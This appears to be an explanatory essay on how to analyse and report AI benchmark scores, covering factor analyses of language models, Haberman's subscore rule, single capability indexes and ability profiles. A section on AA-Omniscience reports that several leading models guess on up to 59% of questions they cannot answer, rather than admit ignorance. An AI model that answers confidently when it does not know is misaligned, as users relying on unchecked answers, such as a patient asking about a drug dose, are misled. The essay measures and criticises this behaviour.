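The published factor scores suggest that a few models had a large influence. One small model, InstructGPT-text-ada-001, accounts for 56% of the variance in the language modelling scores, and two releases of another, InstructGPT-text-davinci-002 and 003, account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores. The reasoning factor could therefore mainly describe how those two releases differed from the other 27 models. Rerunning the analysis without them would be a simple test.

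The language-modelling factor may also reflect how HELM scores the tasks. Four tasks load .80 or more on it. HELM scores at least three of them by how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but scores most of the other tasks by the model's answers. Language-modelling scores correlated −.50 with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, while reasoning scores correlated .44 with it. These opposite correlations with a variable outside the factor analysis are evidence that the two factors measure different things. But instruction tuning changes the probabilities that a model assigns to ordinary text, so the negative correlation does not show that tuned models understand language less well.

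The names of the other factors are also open to dispute. Kearns points out that the comprehension factor includes tasks that Burnell and colleagues themselves labelled domain knowledge, commonsense reasoning and deductive reasoning.

Burnell and colleagues suggest shortening benchmark suites to a few tasks for each broad ability. This could remove singlets such as LSAT, a set of law-school admission questions that the Bayesian analysis did not assign to any factor. LSAT scores may be noisy, or they may measure something that the other 26 tasks miss. Researchers could not tell which from a suite built around the three factors.

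### Four planned factors in 591 language models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) began with a theory of human intelligence. They chose 12 tests, three for each of four abilities: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialised knowledge. They took the scores from a public leaderboard in March 2024 and kept 591 distinct models.

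The planned structure failed because the estimated variance left after the general factor was negative for two of the four abilities, as in a Heywood case. Parallel analysis suggested one dimension, but a one-factor model fitted poorly. A two-factor model also fitted poorly and gave one test a loading of 1.07.

The correlations suggest that the problem was partly how the tests were assigned to abilities. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, was one of the fluid-reasoning tests. It correlated only .45 and .58 with the other two, which were mathematical, but .79 to .95 with the reading and knowledge tests. The failure is therefore good evidence against this grouping, but it only weakly suggests that the models had no fluid-reasoning ability. Ilić and Gignac consider their fluid-reasoning tests no more than acceptable.

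Ilić and Gignac then fitted a model with a general factor and a combined factor for reading and knowledge, and allowed the residuals of three pairs of tests to correlate. The model fitted acceptably on most measures, with a CFI of .984, and the general factor explained 66% of the total variance. But they chose the model's structure after seeing the correlations, and added one of the three pairs based on the program's diagnostics. Two larger samples gave similar results, but these were not an independent check because they came from the same leaderboard download.

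The three pairs are effectively doublets. One pairs European with US history questions, which correlated .97. Another pairs HellaSwag with Winogrande, which correlated .95 although the plan had assigned them to different abilities. In both of these tests, a model picks the option that best completes a text, so the shared format could explain much of the correlation.

Differences in difficulty could explain part of the reading and knowledge factor. The median score was between 54% and 79% on all six reading and knowledge tests, but between 9% and 38% on all five mathematics tests. Ilić and Gignac analyzed raw percentages, which are prone to producing factors that reflect how hard the tests are. Scores on the reading and knowledge factor rose steeply up to about 10 to 15 billion parameters and then stopped improving, as we would expect if the easier tests mainly separated weak models from average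 ones. A real difference between knowledge and mathematics could produce the same pattern, so telling the two explanations apart requires harder knowledge tests and easier mathematics tests.

### Why the studies disagree

Studies of language models have kept anything from one factor to eight:

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule | Factors kept by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
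| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Fit against number of factors | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalue above 1, 85% of variance | 8 |

The three studies with 12 tests or fewer each kept one factor, and the studies with more tests kept at least three. The number of models does not explain this, since a study of 591 models kept one factor and a study of 29 kept three. The pattern arises partly because twelve tests have room for at most four group factors with three tests each, and parallel analysis would rarely find them. The studies also used different rules for deciding how many factors to keep, so much of the disagreement could remain even if every study had sampled the same underlying abilities.

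The general factor depends less on the choice of tests than a minor factor does. *The dependability of general-factor loadings* compared human tests across batteries of different sizes and contents, using three extraction methods, and attributed most of the variation in general loadings to the tests themselves. Removing one test can turn a doublet into a singlet and make a minor factor disappear.

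Families of AI models are clusters of test-takers, and Strauss and Preacher show that ignoring such clusters can produce a false bifactor solution and usually inflates the general loadings. If developers differ in overall quality, part of the general factor may describe differences between developers rather than between models of the same family. An analyst can check for this by subtracting each family's average from its models' scores and repeating the analysis, although this also removes real differences between families.

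Burnell and colleagues and Ilić and Gignac studied models that are now several generations old, and neither suite tested vision or long tasks with tools. Two later studies, one by Zhu and one by Hardy and colleagues, ran stronger checks, such as predicting held-out scores, and Zhu's also covers work with tools. A factor missing from the older studies may have appeared since, as developers began to train models for new kinds of work. A fair test of whether the structure has changed would apply the same rule to old and new models' scores on the same benchmarks, after checking that the scores had not reached the ceiling.

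### Absent, undetectable or an artefact

An analyst needs at least two reliable tests of an ability to conclude that it has no separate factor. Suppose the two vision benchmarks correlate .64 with each other and .64 with every other benchmark. With 96 distinct models, this would rule out a vision factor on which both load more than about .28. With 30 models, loadings up to about .38 would remain possible. An analyst who reports that a factor is absent should therefore state the largest loading that the data cannot rule out.

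A factor is undetectable if the suite could not have revealed it. Every singlet is undetectable, including whatever LSAT may measure beyond the three factors in Burnell and colleagues' study. A doublet is also undetectable if the analyst's rule cannot find doublets.

A factor is an artefact of format if it returns in new models but disappears when the benchmarks' answer formats or graders change. Difficulty can also create an artefact, and the remedy is to match the tests' difficulty. An artefact may still predict performance on work with the same format. For example, a factor for following a strict answer layout could help a customer whose software accepts only that layout, as long as the factor's name does not suggest that it measures reasoning.

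## Deciding which scores to publish

Factor analysis cannot reveal puzzle ability in the invented suite, but the puzzle benchmark's score may still be worth publishing if it is reliable and readers could not work it out from the total. Conversely, an ability can affect several tests and still not be worth reporting as a separate score.

### Haberman's rule

Publishers of educational tests face this decision with subscores, which are scores for parts of a test, such as mathematics or science. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed reporting a subscore only if it predicts the true subscore with less error than the total score does. The true subscore is the average that a test-taker would get on that part over many versions of the test with different questions.

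The analyst rates each prediction by the share of squared error it removes, compared with predicting the average score for everyone. For the subscore, this share equals its reliability. For the total, it equals the squared correlation between the total and the true subscore. The calculation for the puzzle benchmark is:

1. The puzzle score's reliability is .89, so it predicts its own true score with a rating of .89.
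2. The true puzzle score has a covariance of .64 with each of the other six benchmarks and .89 with the puzzle benchmark itself. Its covariance with the seven-test total is 6 × .64 + .89 = 4.73.
3. The variance of the total is 7 plus twice the sum of the 21 correlations, or 34.38.
4. The total's rating is 4.73² / (.89 × 34.38) = .73.

Since .89 is greater than .73, the puzzle score is worth reporting. If the benchmark's specific variance were only .05, its reliability would be .69. The total would then predict the true puzzle score better (.87) than the puzzle score would, and the analyst should leave the puzzle score out. The two scores predict the true puzzle score equally well when the reliability is about .79, which corresponds to a puzzle loading of .39.

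| Score | Rating of its own score | Rating of the total | Report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle benchmark | .89 | .73 | Yes |
| Puzzle benchmark with specific variance of .05 | .69 | .87 | No |
| One plain benchmark | .64 | .91 | No |
| Average of the two vision benchmarks | .94 | .81 | Yes |

A common factor can fail the same test. Suppose all seven benchmarks load .8 on general ability and three of them also load .3 on a coding factor. Three benchmarks are enough to identify the coding loadings. But the average of the three has a reliability of .89, and the total predicts that average's true score with a rating of .90, so a separate coding score would add nothing.

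The true score includes skill with the benchmark's answer format, so a result that passes the rule can be published under the benchmark's name, but not as a measure of "puzzle ability".

### How often subscores pass in human testing

Most subscores on educational tests fail the rule. Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, applied it to 25 tests in use. Sixteen had no subscore that passed, although publishers reported subscores for several of them. Only some subscores passed on the other nine tests, each of which averaged at least 24 questions per subscore. In Sinharay's simulations, a subscore needed about 20 questions and a true correlation with the other subscores below about .85 to pass.

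Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, give the figures for a test for future primary school teachers, with 30 questions per subject:

| Subject | Rating of the subscore | Rating of the total | Rating of a weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | .71 | .72 | .80 |
| Mathematics | .85 | .76 | .87 |
| Social studies | .67 | .74 | .79 |
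| Science | .72 | .79 | .83 |

Only the mathematics subscore passes. To show what happens when publishers report the other subscores anyway, Sinharay and colleagues divided the mathematics and science questions into three short tests, each with ten questions per subject. On the first test, 373 people looked weak in mathematics and strong in science. On the other two, only about half of these people scored higher in science than in mathematics. The science score on the first test also correlated more strongly with the total score on the second test (.50) than with the science score on the second test (.42).

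Benchmarks often have hundreds of questions, so reliability is less of a problem for them than for a ten-question subscore. The .85 limit is more worrying, because Epoch AI's median correlations imply that benchmark categories correlate at about .86, which puts typical category scores at the borderline. This estimate is rough because it treats rank correlations between individual benchmarks as ordinary correlations.

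The weighted average in the table does better than either score alone for all four subjects. For the puzzle benchmark, it would raise the rating from .89 to .91. But it pulls every puzzle score toward what the AI model's other results predict, so an AI model that is unusually good at puzzles would look more ordinary than it is. A gain of .02 is a poor reason to replace the raw score.

The rule's result is uncertain when the table has few AI models. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that the rule uses sample estimates without allowing for sampling error, and Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, shows how to add significance tests. A split-half estimate of .89 from 30 AI models has a 95% interval from about .77 to .95, which includes .79, the value at which the puzzle score stops being worth reporting. With 96 models, the interval is about .84 to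 .93, so the decision is safe because the whole interval is above .79.

### One index

The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces each AI model to one number. Epoch AI justifies this by the high correlations between benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so an AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On the original scale, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had a capability of 2.65 and GPT-4o had 1.77. For an invented benchmark with D = 2 and α = 3, the formula predicts scores of 88% for GPT-5 and 33% for GPT-4o.

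The index's main advantage in a table full of gaps is that it can compare AI models that have never been tested on the same benchmark, provided other models link the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which filled about a fifth of the table's cells. They also checked the index against an outside measure, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. The index explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of task length, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data.

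The main objection to a single number is that it hides specialised strengths. Ho and colleagues accept this, writing that AI capabilities "cannot be fully described by a single number" and that they assumed one for simplicity. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. These differences count as misfit in the index. Epoch AI reports that the index's rank correlations with its component benchmarks have a median of .90 but range from .46 to .96, so the index is a poor guide to at least one of them.

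Another weakness is that the index depends on how developers divide their questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones roughly doubles its weight. Near-duplicate benchmarks therefore distort an index even without a factor analysis.

The latest version of the index uses a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). Better intervals help readers judge whether two models really differ in general capability, but a one-dimensional scale still cannot report a singlet separately.

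Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. A customer who wanted a programming model and looked only at the overall index would have picked Astra, despite its lower software engineering score.

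A high rank on an index also doesn't show that an AI model is good enough for a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, not even the two at the top of its index.

### Factor scores

Some researchers publish a score for each factor. Maimon and colleagues report scores for eight skills, and the paper on the four-axis Bayesian model reports scores for four. Factor scores are attractive because each combines several tests of the same ability, so it depends less on the peculiarities of any one test.

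A factor score measures general ability only slightly better than a simple average does. In the invented suite, the general factor score shares 91.7% of its variance with true general ability, and a simple average of the seven benchmarks shares 91.2%. Factor scores make more difference for smaller dimensions, but in a sparse suite those dimensions have the least certain loadings.

A doublet's factor scores depend on how the analyst divides the loadings. The choice hardly matters for an AI model with similar results on both vision benchmarks, but a model that does much better on one will get a higher vision score if the analyst gives that benchmark the larger loading.

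Factor scores also leave out singlets, so an analyst who publishes factor scores should add any single-test results that pass Haberman's rule, such as the puzzle score.

### Separate benchmark scores

Publishing every benchmark result avoids these problems because it requires no assumptions about common factors. Artificial Analysis (2026) does this alongside its index. When version 5 of the index launched, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest total but led only three of the nine evaluations, and five other models led the remaining six. GPT-6 Astra came second overall and led both science evaluations, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led a coding evaluation despite a total 12 points below the highest.

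Detailed results can also show where two models differ within one benchmark. HLE-Diamond, a test of expert-level questions, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but Claude scored 58% on knowledge and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%.

The drawback is that readers have to decide which differences matter, and some will be due to chance. On the hard subset of CritPt, a physics benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. The subset has 40 questions, so the gap is between four and five questions. If a publisher lists dozens of AI models on many such tests, some will look like specialists by luck. Haberman's rule helps by identifying the scores that add little information beyond the total score.

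### Profiles set in advance

A publisher can also choose the categories before looking at any correlations. *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores AI systems in ten equally weighted cognitive domains. The domains, which include mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory, come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. An ability can get a score even if it does not show up as a common factor among AI models.

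Reporting scores for a fixed list of abilities shows which ones models lack. If no AI model can store new memories for long, they will all score near zero on memory tests. Factor analysis would find no memory factor because the scores hardly vary, but the profile would still show the low memory scores. The list also stays the same when a publisher adds or removes tests, while the meaning of a factor can change.

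However, the list may not match how abilities divide in AI models. Psychologists built the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory largely from factor analyses of human scores, and a version of its grouping failed when Ilić and Gignac tried it on language models. If the grouping doesn't match, a domain score can average tests that have little in common. Equal weights also make auditory processing count as much as mathematics, which suits some purposes but not others.

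Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, which weight each capability by how often it appears in real tasks in that field. These weights are easier to defend to a customer in that field than equal weights. But they give little weight to a capability that a hospital rarely needs, even though it may be the one that matters most when it is needed.

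A different kind of profile starts with people or language models rating how much of each ability a question requires, for example from 0 to 5. For each ability, the analyst then finds the required level at which an AI model's success rate falls to 50% and reports that level as the model's score. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a 2025 paper by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, takes this approach.

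Demand ratings suit a sparse suite because they do not rely on correlations between benchmarks. They work with one benchmark if its questions cover a range of demands, and even with one AI model. They could produce a puzzle score from the puzzle benchmark alone.

However, the scores then depend on the ratings. If the hardest puzzles also have the longest instructions, an AI model that loses track of long instructions will appear bad at puzzles. The raters may also misjudge what makes a question hard for an AI model. A good check is to predict success on new benchmarks in other formats, since mistaken ratings should lead to poor predictions there.

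### Guessing on AA-Omniscience

Late in 2026, leading AI models differed enormously in how often they guessed when they did not know an answer. AA-Omniscience is a test of 3,000 factual questions from Artificial Analysis. It measures accuracy, which is the share of questions answered correctly, and a hallucination rate, which is how often an AI model guesses on the rest instead of admitting that it does not know. The rates below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026):

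| AI model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

Sampling error cannot explain a gap this large. For Gemini 4 Argon, which answered about 48% of the questions correctly, the standard error of the 4% is roughly half a percentage point.

Artificial Analysis gives the hallucination rate a weight of 5% in its Intelligence Index, so the 55-point difference in that rate between Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra changes the index by 2.75 points. When version 5 launched, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 50, even though Argon's lower hallucination rate added 2.3 points to its score. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the index despite having the highest hallucination rate in the table.

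Combining accuracy and guessing within the test also hides the difference. AA-Omniscience's net score adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and ignores questions the model declines to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 46. Those figures imply that Claude answered about 65% of all questions correctly and about 17% wrongly, while Argon answered 48% correctly and 2% wrongly. A user who can check every answer may prefer Claude, but one who has to rely on unchecked answers may prefer Argon.

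In a factor model, if the suite has only one test of guessing, whatever that test measures beyond general ability is a singlet and goes into the test's uniqueness. The test would also have little effect on the general factor score. If it loads .1 on general ability, for example, it would get less than a twentieth of the weight of a plain benchmark that loads .8 in a regression factor score. That weighting is correct for estimating general ability, but readers of the factor scores would learn almost nothing about guessing.

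The importance of guessing for safety depends on how often an AI model guesses and how much harm a wrong answer can do, not on shared variance. Adding a second guessing test could turn the singlet into a doublet without changing how any AI model behaves. If every AI model guessed 59% of the time, there would be no variance to analyse, but a patient who got a confident wrong answer about a drug dose would be in just as much danger.

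A hallucination rate is worth publishing even if it comes from a single test of short factual questions. An AI model that admits ignorance on that test might still invent a source in a long legal document, which is a good reason to name the result after the test and to build a second test in another format. Publishers should also print accuracy next to the hallucination rate, because an AI model could get 0% by declining every question. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 10 percentage points more questions correctly than Argon, but its hallucination rate rose from 4% to 11%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes similar trade-offs in recent research, where gains in safety reduced accuracy and gains in privacy reduced fairness.

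Where a failure is unacceptable, a publisher can use a minimum standard instead of an average, so that good results elsewhere cannot make up for the failure. Artificial Analysis does this within some benchmarks, such as AutomationBench-AA, which tests office workflows. A task in that benchmark scores zero if the AI model breaks a mandatory rule, however much of the task it completed.

### A report for the seven benchmarks

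Suppose an AI model has standardised scores of 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 on the four plain benchmarks, 0.6 and 0.4 on the vision benchmarks, and 2.0 on the puzzle benchmark. An analyst who knows the suite's true correlations and reliabilities could publish this report:

| Result | Score | 95% margin | Tests | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General score | 1.2 | ±0.6 | 7 | .92 |
| Vision benchmarks, average | 0.5 | ±0.5 | 2 | .94 |
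| Vision relative to general ability | −0.8 (range −1.0 to −0.6) | ±1.1 | 2 | .68 |
| Puzzle benchmark, under its own name | 2.0 | ±0.7 | 1 | .89 |

A score of zero is the average of the AI models in the table. For the general score and for vision relative to general ability, the reliability column gives the proportion of variance that the estimated score shares with the true factor.

The vision average shows how well the AI model does on tasks with images, which also depend on its general ability. The relative vision score shows whether the model is better or worse at vision than expected from its general ability. The relative score is much less reliable, because subtracting general ability removes most of the real differences between models but little of the error.

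The range from −1.0 to −0.6 covers every pair of vision loadings that fits the correlations. If the two vision scores had been 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the range would be about −1.5 to −0.1. Reliability estimates narrow the original range, as they do for the loadings. It shrinks to between −0.9 and −0.7 if neither benchmark's reliability can exceed .95, and to −0.8 alone if both reliabilities are .89. The margin of ±1.1 comes separately from error in the benchmark scores and would remain even if the analyst knew the loadings. Since −0.8 is within 1.1 of zero, the report should not describe the AI model as weak at vision.

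The puzzle result supports a firmer statement, that the AI model very probably does better on this benchmark than its general ability would suggest. The other six benchmarks give a general score of 1.0, which predicts a puzzle score of 0.8. The actual score is 1.2 above that prediction, or almost three standard errors. One puzzle test is enough to support this statement, but not to show that the advantage would carry over to other puzzles.

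The puzzle result also raises the general score from 1.0 to 1.2. The analyst should mention this in a note or calculate the general score without the puzzle benchmark. The note should also give the number of distinct AI models and their release dates, since reliability depends on how much those models differ. It should list the abilities that the suite did not test, such as understanding speech, so that readers do not mistake a missing score for an average one.
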